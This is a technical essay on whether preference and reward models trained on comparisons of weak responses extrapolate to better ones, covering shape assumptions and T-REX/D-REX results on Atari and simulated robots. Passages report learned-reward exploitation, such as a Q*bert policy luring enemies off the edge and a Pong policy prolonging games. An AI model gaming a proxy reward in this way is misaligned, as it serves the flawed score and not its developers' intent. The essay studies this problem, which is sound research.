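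The judges' choices are consistent with assuming that length never helps, which would make the padded version no better than the original, or that length never hurts, which would make it no worse. If a developer picked one of these assumptions, that choice would determine how the two versions compare, because the judges' choices don't favor either assumption.

It would be better to replace the assumption about length with evidence from the judges, and weak responses are enough for this. The judges could compare C with a response that is equally correct but two units longer. If they prefer C, the observed differences now include (0, −2), and nine times this difference leads from the padded version to S, so S is better. This conclusion still depends on linearity.

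Linearity can be tested in a similar way, but only near the training comparisons. A response at (3, 5) differs from B exactly as B differs from A, so any linear scoring that ranks B above A must rank this response above B. If judges preferred B, no linear scoring would fit their choices. If they preferred the new response, a developer would still not know whether judges who like extra length up to 20 units dislike it beyond that.

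The rule uses only the order of the responses, but rates of agreement contain more information. Suppose that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that 73% prefer B to A and 73% prefer C to B. Both gaps are then about 1, which gives weights of (1, 0) and determines the prediction for every comparison, so padding makes no difference. But the effects of small errors in these rates grow with distance. If 75% preferred B to A, which are both weak responses, the weight on length would be 0.10, and the model would predict that 87% of judges prefer the padded version of S to the original. If 71% preferred B to A, the prediction would be 14%.

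### Gains and losses outside the compared levels

A similar rule works for scores that are not linear. In *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps*, Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015) score an option by adding up a contribution from each criterion, which can be any function that rises as the option improves on that criterion. They prove that X is necessarily preferred to Y if the difference between them can be built from the observed preferences and improvements on single criteria. Their rule uses steps between the levels that appear in the comparisons instead of raw feature differences.

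Their running example is about renting an office. The offices in the comparisons have a commute of 15 or 50 minutes, 200 or 400 square metres, a cost of 5,000 or 12,000, and either a gym or no gym. The tenant states three preferences:

- A large office with a short commute, a high cost and no gym is better than a small, cheap one with a long commute and a gym.
- A small, cheap office with a long commute and no gym is better than a large, expensive one with a long commute and a gym.
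- That large, expensive office is better than a small, expensive one with a short commute and no gym.

The choice is between two offices that appear in none of the three preferences. The first is 45 minutes away, has 450 square metres and no gym, and costs 5,000. The second is 15 minutes away, has 180 square metres and a gym, and costs 12,500. Counting the first preference once and the other two twice each gives exactly the steps that separate the two offices, so the first office is necessarily preferred.

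Some of these figures, including the 450 square metres and the cost of 12,500, lie outside the compared levels. They don't weaken the conclusion, because they favour the winning office, but they don't strengthen it either. A compatible scoring may barely rise above 400 square metres, so the extra 50 add nothing to the argument. A loss outside the compared levels, however, can leave the choice unsettled. If the first office were 55 minutes away, the last five minutes could outweigh everything else combined, and no number of comparisons between the original levels could settle the choice in its favour.

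This asymmetry is a problem for a preference model that has to score unusually good behaviour. Under these weaker assumptions, exceptional strengths do not help show that a response is better, while a single weakness worse than any in the comparisons makes it impossible to conclude that the response is better than one without that weakness. Linear scores avoid the problem only because they fix the value of each further unit.

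### Too many features

The office and essay examples have few features. When there are more features than independent comparisons, the observed differences span only a flat slice of the feature space, like a sheet of paper in a room. The cone lies inside that slice, so it has zero volume. If someone then changes a response in a random direction, the comparison between the old and new versions is almost certain to be unsettled.

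A single new feature can leave the comparison between S and C unsettled. Suppose S cites its sources, which A, B and C never do. With citations as a third feature, S − C becomes (7, 8, 1), and no combination of (1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0) can produce the final 1. Some compatible scorings penalise citations so heavily that S scores below C. Assuming that citations never lower a score would settle the comparison again, but excellent responses may do many things that weak ones never do, and each would need its own assumption.

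Economists face a similar shortage when they apply experiments to a new country. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, use trials of small loans in six countries to predict their effect in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Nine terms describe the lending conditions, but six countries provide at most five independent comparisons, so at least four combinations of the coefficients remain unknown, however many households each trial includes. The paper also gives a simpler example with two conditions. Under linearity, the effects at (0, 0) and (1, 1) determine the effect at (2, 2) exactly but leave the effect at (1, 0) open, although (1, 0) is closer to both places than (2, 2) is. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding restrictions one at a time, such as a cap on the size of each coefficient, and reporting how each one narrows the range of possible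 effects. If no coefficients fit after a restriction is added, the restriction contradicts the evidence.

Large preference datasets contain many more than five comparisons, but how much they settle depends on how many different directions those comparisons cover. A hundred thousand comparisons between similar responses may cover few. The rule also assumes that the features are known and fixed, whereas a neural network learns its features during training. Allowing for other features that would have fitted equally well adds to the set of compatible scorings, which can only reduce the number of comparisons on which they all agree.

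### Counting the scorings that agree

Because strict agreement is rare, an analyst might instead calculate the share of compatible scorings that rate X higher. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (Corrente, Greco and Zappalà, 2024) reports such shares alongside necessary and possible preference. It samples compatible value functions and counts how often one option scores higher than another.

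The share depends on how one samples the compatible scorings. In the essay example, if every direction of the weights is equally likely, 72% of compatible scorings prefer T to C. If length is measured in units ten times as large, the same procedure gives 97%, although the responses and the judges' choices are the same. A share like this can be useful when there is a good reason for the sampling rule, but otherwise it partly reflects the choice of units.

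Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) use a related measure in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, which introduced the D-REX method. They define the ambiguity of a linear reward as the volume of the set of weights that fit the data, and they show that rankings can reduce it. In their simplest case, an agent has three possible actions, and an expert demonstrates the best one. The demonstration fits a reward function that treats the other two as equally good, even if one is far worse. Ranking all three actions rules out that reward function.

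A complete ranking of all policies provably never leaves more ambiguity than knowing only the best policy, because the ranking includes the fact that the best policy beats every other. A ranking of weak policies alone doesn't include that fact, so the proof doesn't cover such a ranking.

Their most striking result is about speed. Each comparison confines the weights to one side of a boundary through zero, called a half-space constraint. To reduce the ambiguity by x%, they conclude, it is enough to have

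k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random constraints. For a 99% reduction this gives 6.6, so seven comparisons should be enough.

The proof assumes that each comparison removes half of the remaining false scorings. That is about right for the first comparison, but with few features it soon fails, because false scorings that resemble the true one are hard to remove. With two features, weights that point 18 degrees away from the true ones disagree with them on only one random comparison in ten. The average share of weight directions left after k random comparisons in this two-feature case is 1/(k + 1), so seven comparisons leave an eighth of them, and removing 99% takes 99 comparisons.

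With 100 features the formula is nearly correct, and seven random comparisons remove about 99% of the volume. In that many dimensions, almost every direction is close to perpendicular to the true one, so almost every false scoring gets about half of random comparisons wrong. But most of the remaining scorings are also close to perpendicular. A developer could therefore remove 99% of the ambiguity, measured by volume, and still have a scoring that is hardly better than chance: one picked at random from those that remain agrees with the true scoring on only about 51% of new random comparisons. With two features the figure is 89%, even though seven comparisons remove much less of the volume. The settled directions also still have zero volume in the 100-feature case, because seven is fewer than 100.

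Comparisons along a single line of improvement are far from random. In a series of responses such as (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), every difference is a multiple of (1, 1), so the first comparison removes half of the directions and the rest remove none. The comparisons among A, B and C are almost as uninformative. The first two leave 45% of directions, while two random ones would leave a third on average. Comparing C with A adds nothing, because that difference is the sum of the other two. Any other comparison in which the winner gains between one and two units of length for each unit of correctness also adds nothing.

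Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random constraints is infeasible in practice. D-REX adds random actions to one imitated policy at increasing rates and ranks the runs on the assumption that more noise means worse behaviour. Runs at different noise levels can differ in many ways, so they provide more than one distinct constraint. But the exponential result gives no reason to expect these rankings to separate features that deteriorate together as noise increases, as correctness and length do in the essay example.

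### When comparisons recover the whole preference

Compatible preferences can converge on a single one even without an assumption of linearity. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020) imagine an experimenter who offers a subject one pair of alternatives after another. After each choice, the experimenter picks any preference from a permitted class that fits all the choices so far. Their theorem gives conditions under which these picks approach the same preference, however the experimenter chooses among those that fit.

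The theorem has three premises. The first is a technical condition on the space of alternatives, which holds for any space described by a finite list of numerical features. The second is that the permitted preferences must be locally strict and form a closed class. Locally strict means that if x is at least as good as y, some alternative near x is strictly better than some alternative near y, which rules out broad regions of indifference. Closed means that a series of permitted preferences cannot approach one that is not permitted. The third is that the experiments must be exhaustive, so that their alternatives come arbitrarily close to every alternative in the space and the subject eventually compares every pair of the alternatives used.

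Comparing only weak behaviours violates the third premise. Suppose that the amount of detail in a response runs from 0 to 1, and judges compare only responses with 0.5 or less. Suppose also that the permitted class contains two preferences, one that favours more detail throughout and one that favours more detail up to 0.5 and less after that. Both preferences are locally strict, and a class of two is closed. However many pairs the judges compare, the two preferences agree on all of them but disagree about whether 0.9 is better than 0.5. This leaves an interval of responses with no comparison nearby, and the first two premises do not make up for it.

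Noise is a much smaller obstacle. In a second theorem, Chambers and colleagues let the subject make mistakes of an unknown kind, as long as the subject is always more likely to choose the better alternative. The experimenter then picks the permitted preference that contradicts the fewest choices, and this estimate also converges on the true preference. But the pairs must come from a distribution that covers the whole space, so this theorem, like the first, requires strong alternatives.

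Comparisons that cover the whole space aren't enough if the class of permitted preferences is too flexible. *Preference Identification* (2018), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a subject who always prefers the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. After any finite number of choices between fractions strictly inside that interval, some continuous preference fits every choice and still ranks 0 above 1. A neural network that can give one score to a whole region of responses violates local strictness, so the theorem would not apply to it even if judges had compared responses of every quality.

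Chambers and colleagues note that the experimenter needs to cover only part of the space if choices there already identify every preference in the class. This is true of linear scores. If judges compared weak responses that differed slightly in every possible direction, their choices would determine the weights up to scale, and those weights would determine every comparison at any distance from the training range. The developer would then need no strong responses, but would be relying on linearity where no judge had tested it.

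## What assumptions about shape add outside the data

Linearity is one of several assumptions a developer can make about the shape of a score beyond the training range. Their effects are clearest when the developer knows every score gap inside the range exactly, so we assume this for now.

The score can take any value outside the range of the data, even if we assume it is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves that, for any way of extending the function beyond the data, another continuous function fits the data just as well and makes the worst-case error as large as one likes. One can construct it by taking any continuous function that fits and bending it only where there are no data. Preferences need not even be continuous, since one wrong digit can turn a good answer about medicine into a dangerous one.

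### More never hurts

A score is monotone in a feature if more of the feature never lowers it. Monotonicity was enough to settle the comparison between responses T and C, which differed only in correctness, but it determines only the direction of a change. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) measures how undetermined a class of functions is by how much two members that agree on all the data can differ outside it. For monotone functions, this difference has no upper limit, even close to the data. A summary with nine correct facts scores at least as high as an otherwise identical one with six, but the gap could be 0.001 or 1,000.

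One assumption about shape is that more of a feature never makes a response worse. Within the range of the training comparisons, judges can refute this by preferring a response with less of the feature. Beyond that range, the assumption's credibility depends on the feature. One more correct fact rarely makes a summary worse if the length stays the same, but length, politeness and caution usually help only up to a point. The assumption is doubtful for citations, because a policy can add them without making its claims any better supported.

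### Slopes no more extreme than those observed

A limit on the slope makes the uncertainty finite. If a one-unit change in a feature can change the score by at most K, then two functions that agree at the edge of the data can differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ beyond it. They differ by that much when one rises at the maximum rate and the other falls at the same rate. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* gives a matching bound on squared error, which in the simplest case is 4K²δ² and so quadruples when the distance doubles.

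The developer still needs a value for K. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, take the limits from the data, by assuming that slopes outside the range are no more extreme than those inside. For any observed point x₀ and new point x, this gives

f(x₀) + lowest slope × distance ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + highest slope × distance

where the slopes are the lowest and highest anywhere in the data, measured in the direction from x₀ to x. Each starting point gives valid bounds, so one keeps the highest of the lower bounds and the lowest of the upper ones. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the true function lies between these extrapolation bounds whenever the assumption holds. On a closed and bounded domain they also prove that the assumption cannot support tighter ones, because functions that satisfy it come arbitrarily close to both.

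Suppose judges have compared responses with between 0 and 1 unit of some feature, and the score's slope there varies between 0.5 and 2. If the slope stays within those bounds outside the data, a response at 3, two units past the edge, must score between 1 and 4 higher than a response at 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, between 73% and 98% of judges would prefer it. The bounds therefore determine which response is preferred, but not how strongly. They also order two responses that are both outside the range, since one at 4 must score between 0.5 and 2 higher than one at 3. A developer who needs a single figure for the response at 3 can use the midpoint, 2.5 above the score at 1, which Pfister and Bühlmann show has the smallest worst-case squared error.

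Scores are easier to estimate between compared responses than beyond them. If judges could also compare the response at 3, and its score turned out to be 3.5 above the score at 1, the score at 2 would be between 1.5 and 2 above the score at 1. Without that comparison, the range is 0.5 to 2. All of these calculations need score gaps, which a noiseless judge's choices don't provide.

A developer can also use the width of the bounds to judge which predictions to distrust. Pfister and Bühlmann divide this width by the typical size of the noise to get an extrapolation score. The score can be more informative than distance from the data. For example, if quality depends only on correctness, a response in a very unusual style may be far from every example and still easy to score. In simulations where half the test points were outside the data, errors rose after the first half of the predictions when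 sorted by distance, but only after about three-quarters when sorted by extrapolation score.

Pfister and Bühlmann also tested the assumption on real data, predicting the leaf mass of trees from crown area and the age of abalone from shell measurements. They sorted the examples by crown area or shell length, divided them into eight parts and hid one part at a time. For some hidden parts, the 80% intervals from standard methods contained noticeably fewer than 80% of outcomes. Intervals based on extrapolation bounds avoided this, though they were sometimes wider than necessary. The result is encouraging, but only the two parts at the ends of the range test prediction beyond the observed values, since the other six are gaps between them. Pfister and Bühlmann acknowledge that any guarantee for extrapolation rests on "uncheckable conditions".

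### A score with a peak

The bounds can fail badly when a feature helps only up to a point. Suppose the value of an explanation depends on its length in pages, x, as

u(x) = x − 0.1x²

The value of an explanation rises to a peak of 2.5 at five pages and then falls, but the judges have compared only explanations of up to two pages. In that range the slope drops from 1 to 0.6, and the score at two pages is 1.6. Extending those slopes over the next ten pages gives bounds of 1.6 + 6 = 7.6 and 1.6 + 10 = 11.6 for the score of a twelve-page explanation. Its true value is −2.4. The bounds imply that more than 99% of judges would prefer the twelve-page explanation to the two-page one, when fewer than 2% actually would.

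Other assumptions give very different answers from the same perfect knowledge of the first two pages.

| Assumption about explanations over two pages | Score at twelve pages |
|---|---|
| Value has no sudden jumps | Anything |
| More pages never hurt | 1.6 or more |
| A page changes the value by at most 1, up or down | −8.4 to 11.6 |
| Each page helps by between 0.6 and 1, as before | 7.6 to 11.6 |
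| Each page helps as much as at the edge of the data | 7.6 |
| Further pages make no difference | 1.6 |
| The benefit of a page keeps shrinking at the same rate | −2.4 |

The last assumption, used in the second-order version of Pfister and Bühlmann's method, limits how fast the slope changes instead of limiting the slope itself. It gives exactly the right answer here because the example is a quadratic, whose slope changes at a constant rate. If readers stopped at the fifth page, the value would stay at 2.5 from there on, and the second-order prediction would be wrong too. No comparison between explanations of up to two pages can distinguish these cases.

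Data inside the range can still show that slopes outside it may break the assumed bounds. If the developer had hidden all the data over one page, the remaining slopes would have been between 0.8 and 1, which would have put the predicted score at two pages between 1.7 and 1.9. The actual score is 1.6, just below the lower bound. The lowest slope is also at the edge of the data, which is a good reason to doubt that slopes further out stay above it. But a score that rose in a straight line for two pages and bent only afterwards would pass both checks.

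Applied to preferences, the first-order assumption means that every further unit helps at least as much as the least helpful unit so far. This is reasonable for a short step, such as from six correct facts to seven, but much less reasonable for a sixfold increase in length.

The bounds also depend on the units in which a feature is measured. Suppose each doubling of the time spent on research adds 1 to a report's score, and judges have compared reports based on one to four hours of work. With time measured in hours, the first-order bounds place a sixteen-hour report between 6.3 and 19.3 points above a one-hour report. With time measured in doublings, the slope is constant and both bounds are 4, which is correct. A developer who knows that a feature has diminishing returns of this kind can measure it in doublings.

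### Adding up separate features

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* extends the result for linear scores to any weighted sum of known functions, provided the data are enough to tell those functions apart. A developer who assumed that value was a weighted sum of x and x² would have found the correct score for the twelve-page explanation. The method works only if the assumed list of functions is right.

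Additivity is a weaker assumption than linearity. The score is a sum of curves, one for each feature, and each curve can have any shape. Separate data on each feature then determine the score of every combination within the observed ranges, but not the score once any feature goes outside its range.

Additivity assumes that the value of one feature doesn't depend on the others. Suppose a plain, correct answer scores 0, polishing it adds 1, and introducing an error subtracts 2. Under additivity, a polished answer with the error scores −1 and a plain answer with the same error scores −2, so 73% of judges should prefer the polished one. But polish can make an error more convincing. If the polished wrong answer deserved −4, only 12% of well-informed judges would prefer it. A set of comparisons between the two wrong answers would reveal the problem, but the training data won't include any if each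 comparison changes only one feature of the plain, correct answer. Additivity is easy to believe for spelling and layout, but not for accuracy and persuasiveness.

### Noise that reaches past the data

All the assumptions so far restrict the function itself. Shen and Meinshausen show that an assumption about noise can take the place of some of these restrictions. Usually, statisticians assume that noise comes after the function:

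Y = g(X) + noise

Here X is the input and Y the outcome. The alternative is that noise changes the input before the function acts on it:

Y = g(X + noise)

If X is never above 2 but the noise can add as much as 1 to it, some of the observed outcomes are values of g at inputs between 2 and 3. These outcomes contain information about g beyond the observed range of X.

To use this information, one has to work out how large the noise was. Suppose that the top tenth of outcomes at X = 1 begins at the same value as the median outcome at X = 1.5. If g is increasing and the median noise is zero, the top tenth of the noise must begin at 0.5. Because the noise has the same distribution at every X, the top tenth of outcomes at X = 2 begins at g(2.5). Estimating the noise this way requires the whole distribution of outcomes at each input, and an ordinary regression estimates only the average.

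Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, trains a neural network to simulate outcomes. Its loss is the average distance between simulated and real outcomes, minus half the average distance between pairs of simulated outcomes for the same input. The second term stops the network from always predicting the median. They prove that if noise is added to the input before g is applied, the method with unlimited data recovers a nonlinear, strictly increasing g past the edge of the data, up to a distance equal to the maximum size of the noise. If the noise is unbounded, the method recovers g at any distance. If the noise is added after g is applied, the same assumptions leave g completely undetermined outside the data.

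In a test on air-quality measurements, engression and ordinary networks were trained to predict one pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the second pollutant's readings. Engression stayed accurate for some distance past the training data and then drifted moderately, while the ordinary networks' predictions scattered widely. Another test used a quadratic example in which the noise was added after the function was applied. With data at only two inputs, engression fitted the straight line through them. A straight line is a sensible fallback for many curves but not for one with a peak, such as u, where the line through the values at one and two pages gives 8.6 at twelve.

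The noise in human choices, as the Bradley–Terry model describes it, does not help a preference model extrapolate. The Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to a judge who adds a separate random error to each response's score and then picks the higher total. Because the noise comes after the score function, it provides information about the gap between the two responses' scores, but none about a response that is better than both.

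Some human error does occur before the judge values the summary. A judge may count seven correct facts where there are six, and then judge the summary by how much they value seven. Even so, a choice between two summaries hides most of the information about that value. If more facts are always better, a judge who sees seven facts in one summary and six in the other picks the first, however much the seventh fact adds. The choices therefore show how accurately judges count, but not the shape of the score.

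Ratings or payments, like those Whitfill and Slocum collected, could reveal more, because the value of the imagined seventh fact would affect the rating or payment. Ratings could also partly test whether the noise comes early. Early noise has less effect where the score is flatter, so it should make ratings of two-page explanations in the peaked example vary about 40% less than ratings of very short ones. But other factors could produce the same pattern, for example clearer standards for longer explanations. Real ratings would probably contain both kinds of noise, a case that Shen and Meinshausen treat only with an example. Even in the best case, judges who miscount by one fact provide no information about summaries with three more facts.

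### Interactions from one feature at a time

Early noise can also replace the assumption of additivity. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, consider experiments that change one feature at a time and try to predict what happens when several change together. Their method, DExtrI, models the outcome as a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, plus terms of the form

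g(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + noise)

Noise inside g has the same effect as a change in another feature. Suppose the outcome is e raised to the power x₁ + x₂ + noise. The median outcome is 1 when both features are 0 and 2.7 when either one is 1. If the features' effects on the median were additive, it would be 4.4 when both are 1, but it is 7.4. Data with x₂ fixed at 0 already show this faster growth, because a noise value of 1 raises the outcome exactly as raising x₂ to 1 would.

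Šola and colleagues prove that data on single features determine the outcome for all combinations within the observed ranges. The theorem requires that the noise be unbounded and that the interaction part always increase with the noise. Each interaction must also involve a different set of features, its curve must come from a particular family that excludes polynomials, and the noise must enter different interactions at different rates. The neural network they use in practice doesn't enforce all of these conditions, and they leave open how well the method works when the conditions are only roughly true.

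The experiments are therefore important evidence, but their results for drugs are mixed. The table gives the mean squared error on drug combinations after training on single drugs, divided by the variance of the training outcomes.

| Data | DExtrI | Additive network | Engression | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil (38 drugs) | 1.05 | 1.68 | 1.48 | 2.52 |
| ALMANAC (101 drugs) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

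On the O'Neil data, DExtrI was clearly the best of the four, but its typical error was about as large as the whole spread of outcomes among single drugs. On ALMANAC, the simple additive model was the best. DExtrI did better at predicting how well a machine-learning model would perform when five of its settings changed together. With only 39 training observations per task, it had the lowest average error on seven of eight tasks, though one of the seven was practically a tie. It also had the lowest average error on six other datasets whose training examples were unusual in at most one respect.

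For a preference model, the corresponding data would be ratings of responses that each differ from a standard response in one way. The extra assumption is that a judge's error about one feature acts like a real change in another. This is plausible if judges form one overall impression of quality and misjudge it slightly. It is much less plausible when combining features changes what one of them means, as when polish helps to hide an error.

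### Continuing the trend among the rarest examples

In *Progression*, Buriticá and Engelke (2024) use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as floods, to avoid choosing between early and late noise. They first replace each input and each outcome with a number that reflects only how rare it is. A value at the start of the top 1% becomes 3.9, one at the start of the top 0.1% becomes 6.2, and each further tenfold increase in rarity adds 2.3. If the outcome always rises with the input and there is no noise, the top 1% of inputs produce the top 1% of outcomes, so each input gets the same number as its outcome, however curved the original relationship was.

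With noise, the method assumes that the relationship becomes nearly a straight line among the largest inputs:

median y* ≈ ax* + b(x*)^β

Here x* and y* are the new numbers, a is between −1 and 1, and β is at least 0 but less than 1. One fits this line near the edge of the data, extends it, and converts the result back to the original units with standard formulas for the tails of distributions. Buriticá and Engelke show that the assumption holds for many models with late noise and for the early noise of engression. They also prove that the relative error of the extended prediction shrinks to zero as the line's starting point moves further into the tail, within limits that depend on the distributions.

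A small relative error in scores does not guarantee that a preference model ranks responses correctly. If two excellent responses have true scores of 100 and 102, an error of 2% in each can reverse their order. Adding 1,000 to every score would also make the relative errors smaller without changing any comparison.

The method also measures distance from the data by how rare a response is. This suits a developer who has seen the best of a few hundred responses from a language model and wants to score the best of ten thousand, assuming that whatever distinguishes the top 1% also distinguishes the top 0.01%. It is less suited to scoring a new policy's responses if the old policy would never write them. If the data stop at two pages, the peaked score is still rising there, so the method would extend it upwards.

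### What a neural network assumes

A developer who makes no explicit assumption about shape still gets one from the learning algorithm. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, typically predict a constant beyond the range of the data. Adding pages to an explanation that is already longer than any in the data then doesn't change its predicted score.

For neural networks, the assumption depends on the activation function, the simple nonlinear step applied at each unit. The most common choice in simple networks is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the predictions of such networks approach a straight line along a ray from the origin out through the data, with an error in the slope that shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In experiments,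 this happened almost immediately outside the training data. The networks therefore failed to continue quadratics, square roots and cosines, even when they had fitted these functions well inside the training range.

Using a ReLU network as a preference model means assuming that whatever helps at the edge of the data will keep helping at a constant rate indefinitely. The rate can differ by direction, so this is a weaker assumption than a single linear score. It is a poor match for any feature whose benefit peaks and then declines. Networks with tanh activations, which level off for large inputs, extrapolated well on targets that level off in the same way and badly on others. The choice of activation function is therefore an assumption about whether benefits continue or run out, although developers rarely choose it for that reason.

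A ReLU network can extrapolate badly even when the true score is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that the network learns a linear function everywhere if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. If features are measured from a typical response, the data must include responses with more and with less of each feature, in all combinations. Errors outside the data were much larger when the researchers held one feature constant or allowed some features to take only positive values. Linear regression can recover the weights from data on only one side of the origin, provided that the features vary independently. Comparisons in which good writing and accuracy always rise together meet neither method's requirement.

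The proofs cover two-layer networks of unlimited width, trained on numerical outcomes in an idealised way. The experiments extend the straight-line result to deeper networks of the same simple type. A preference model built from a language model is a different kind of network. Its input is text, so no obvious straight line runs from a mediocre essay to an excellent one. It also usually rescales its internal numbers at each layer, which prevents the score from growing without limit.

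Developers can also choose the shape deliberately. Xu and colleagues found that networks for problems on graphs, such as finding shortest paths, could handle much larger graphs than those in training if the researchers built the problem's nonlinear steps into the architecture or the input features, so that the network had only linear relationships left to learn. Developers of a preference model can do the same by measuring research time in doublings, but only if they already know how the benefits of research diminish. They can't learn how those benefits diminish for strong reports from comparisons between weak ones.

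## Reward extrapolation from ranked play in robots and video games

Experiments can show how often extrapolation works. Video games and simulated robots suit such experiments because they come with an exact score. Researchers can train a preference model on rankings of poor play without giving it the score, then use the score to check the model's ratings of good play. A score that is hidden from the model and treated as the truth is called the gold score.

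### Learning a reward from 12 games

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX. Earlier methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations usually looked for one that made the demonstrator's behaviour nearly optimal, so the resulting policies rarely did much better than the demonstrator. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, for example. T-REX looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, which rules out zero everywhere as soon as one demonstration ranks above another. It has four steps:

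1. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best. The experiments on Atari video games used 12 demonstrations per game, so each ranking contained 66 comparisons.
2. The algorithm repeatedly picks two demonstrations and cuts a segment of equal length from each, usually 50 to 100 observations long. It labels the segment from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. Some labels are wrong, because a good game can contain a bad minute. Most Atari games used 6,000 such pairs.
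3. A neural network gives a reward to each observation. Training follows the Bradley–Terry model, with the sum of the rewards in a segment as its score.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a new policy to collect as much of the learned reward as it can, without ever receiving the gold score.

To make the Atari demonstrations, the researchers trained a program to play using the real score, saved a copy at regular intervals and recorded a game by each copy. They ranked the recordings by real score and masked the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network could not read them.

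In each training pair, the segment from the better game starts at the same time step as the other segment or later. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than random segments, probably in part because it encourages rewards that rise as a game advances. It also means that a network could label most pairs correctly just by measuring how far each game had advanced. Progress is often a good guide to quality, but its link to the labels comes partly from how the researchers chose the segments, as well as from the rankings.

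The table gives the average gold score of the trained policies. Its last two columns come from a second experiment, in which paid workers compared the same demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' rankings | Accuracy of workers' rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
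| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and scored more than twice as much in four of them. Neither of two standard imitation methods beat the best demonstration in any game. However, these results come from the best of three training runs, which the researchers picked using the gold score. A developer who needs a preference model because there is no gold score could not pick a run this way.

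### Improved policies and extrapolated rewards

A policy can beat every demonstration even if the learned reward extrapolates badly, so Brown and colleagues tested the rewards separately. They compared predicted totals with gold scores on games played much better than any demonstration. In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, the predictions kept rising with the gold score. In Space Invaders, the learned reward was highest for a screen with no aliens left. No demonstration had got that far, so this is good evidence that the reward extrapolated beyond its training range.

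The predictions were much worse in the other three games. In Q\*bert, they correlated poorly with the gold score, yet the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It repeatedly scored points by luring an enemy off the edge of the playing area, which no demonstration had done. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. Dragging games out reduces the margin of defeat, so the policy still beat the best demonstration, which had lost by six points. In Hero, a maze game with several objectives, the policy scored zero.

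Results for simulated robots were mixed too. The task was to move forward as fast as possible, and the demonstrations again came from a partly trained program. On the two-legged HalfCheetah, T-REX covered a distance of 46.9 after learning from the nine worst demonstrations, the best of which covered 12.5. With 24 demonstrations, the best of which covered 89.9, it covered 143.4, while a policy trained on the true reward covered 199.1. On the one-legged Hopper, T-REX covered 15.1 using demonstrations that reached only 3.7, close to the true-reward policy's 15.9. But on the four-legged Ant, where the learned reward correlated less well with the true one, it covered only 7.3, although the best of its 40 demonstrations covered 54.6.

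The worst HalfCheetah demonstrations showed the robot crawling, and the policy trained from them crawled faster. The learned reward favored speed, but the policy still moved much like the demonstrator. Only the better demonstrations led to a nearly optimal gait.

### Human players and human judges

Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX on recordings of novice human players, ranked by their game scores. T-REX beat the best human score in Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It scored lower than the best human in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600). Like Hero, these two games involve navigating a maze while balancing several objectives.

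For the workers' rankings in the table, six people judged each pair of videos, and the researchers used the most common answer, leaving out ties and pairs where most were unsure. The policies beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The Enduro score collapsed, which is unsurprising when 41% of the labels were wrong. But the Beam Rider score was slightly higher than with the true ranking, even though its labels were hardly more accurate than Enduro's. The Q\*bert score doubled, although a quarter of the labels were wrong. Each game had only three training runs, and a high Q\*bert score is weak evidence about the reward.

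In a controlled test on Hopper, the researchers swapped neighbouring demonstrations in the true ranking and found that T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. They also ranked the robot demonstrations by when the learning program produced them, without using their scores. This worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases, so the order of a learner's attempts can replace a judge's ranking if later attempts are usually better.

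### Rankings made from noise

D-REX first uses behavioural cloning to train a policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each state. It then makes its own ranking by adding random actions to that policy. The remaining steps are the same as in T-REX.

Brown and colleagues justify the ranking with a simple model. If the clone chooses the best action with probability β, a share ε of its actions is random, and there are many possible actions, then the share of suboptimal actions is about

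1 − β(1 − ε)

A clone that is right 60% of the time is wrong 40% of the time without noise, 70% when half its actions are random, and 100% when all of them are. The comparisons therefore cover play from random up to the clone's level, and judging anything better than the clone requires extrapolation.

D-REX learned from ten demonstrations per Atari game and one for each of two robots. Again taking the best of three training runs, it beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all except Pong. T-REX and D-REX both squash the learned Atari rewards into the range from 0 to 1 before training the policy, so each extra moment of play earns some reward. In games where survival brings points, that alone might be enough to produce a high score. To test this, the researchers trained a control policy with a reward of 1 at every step, which contains no information about the demonstrations.

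| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
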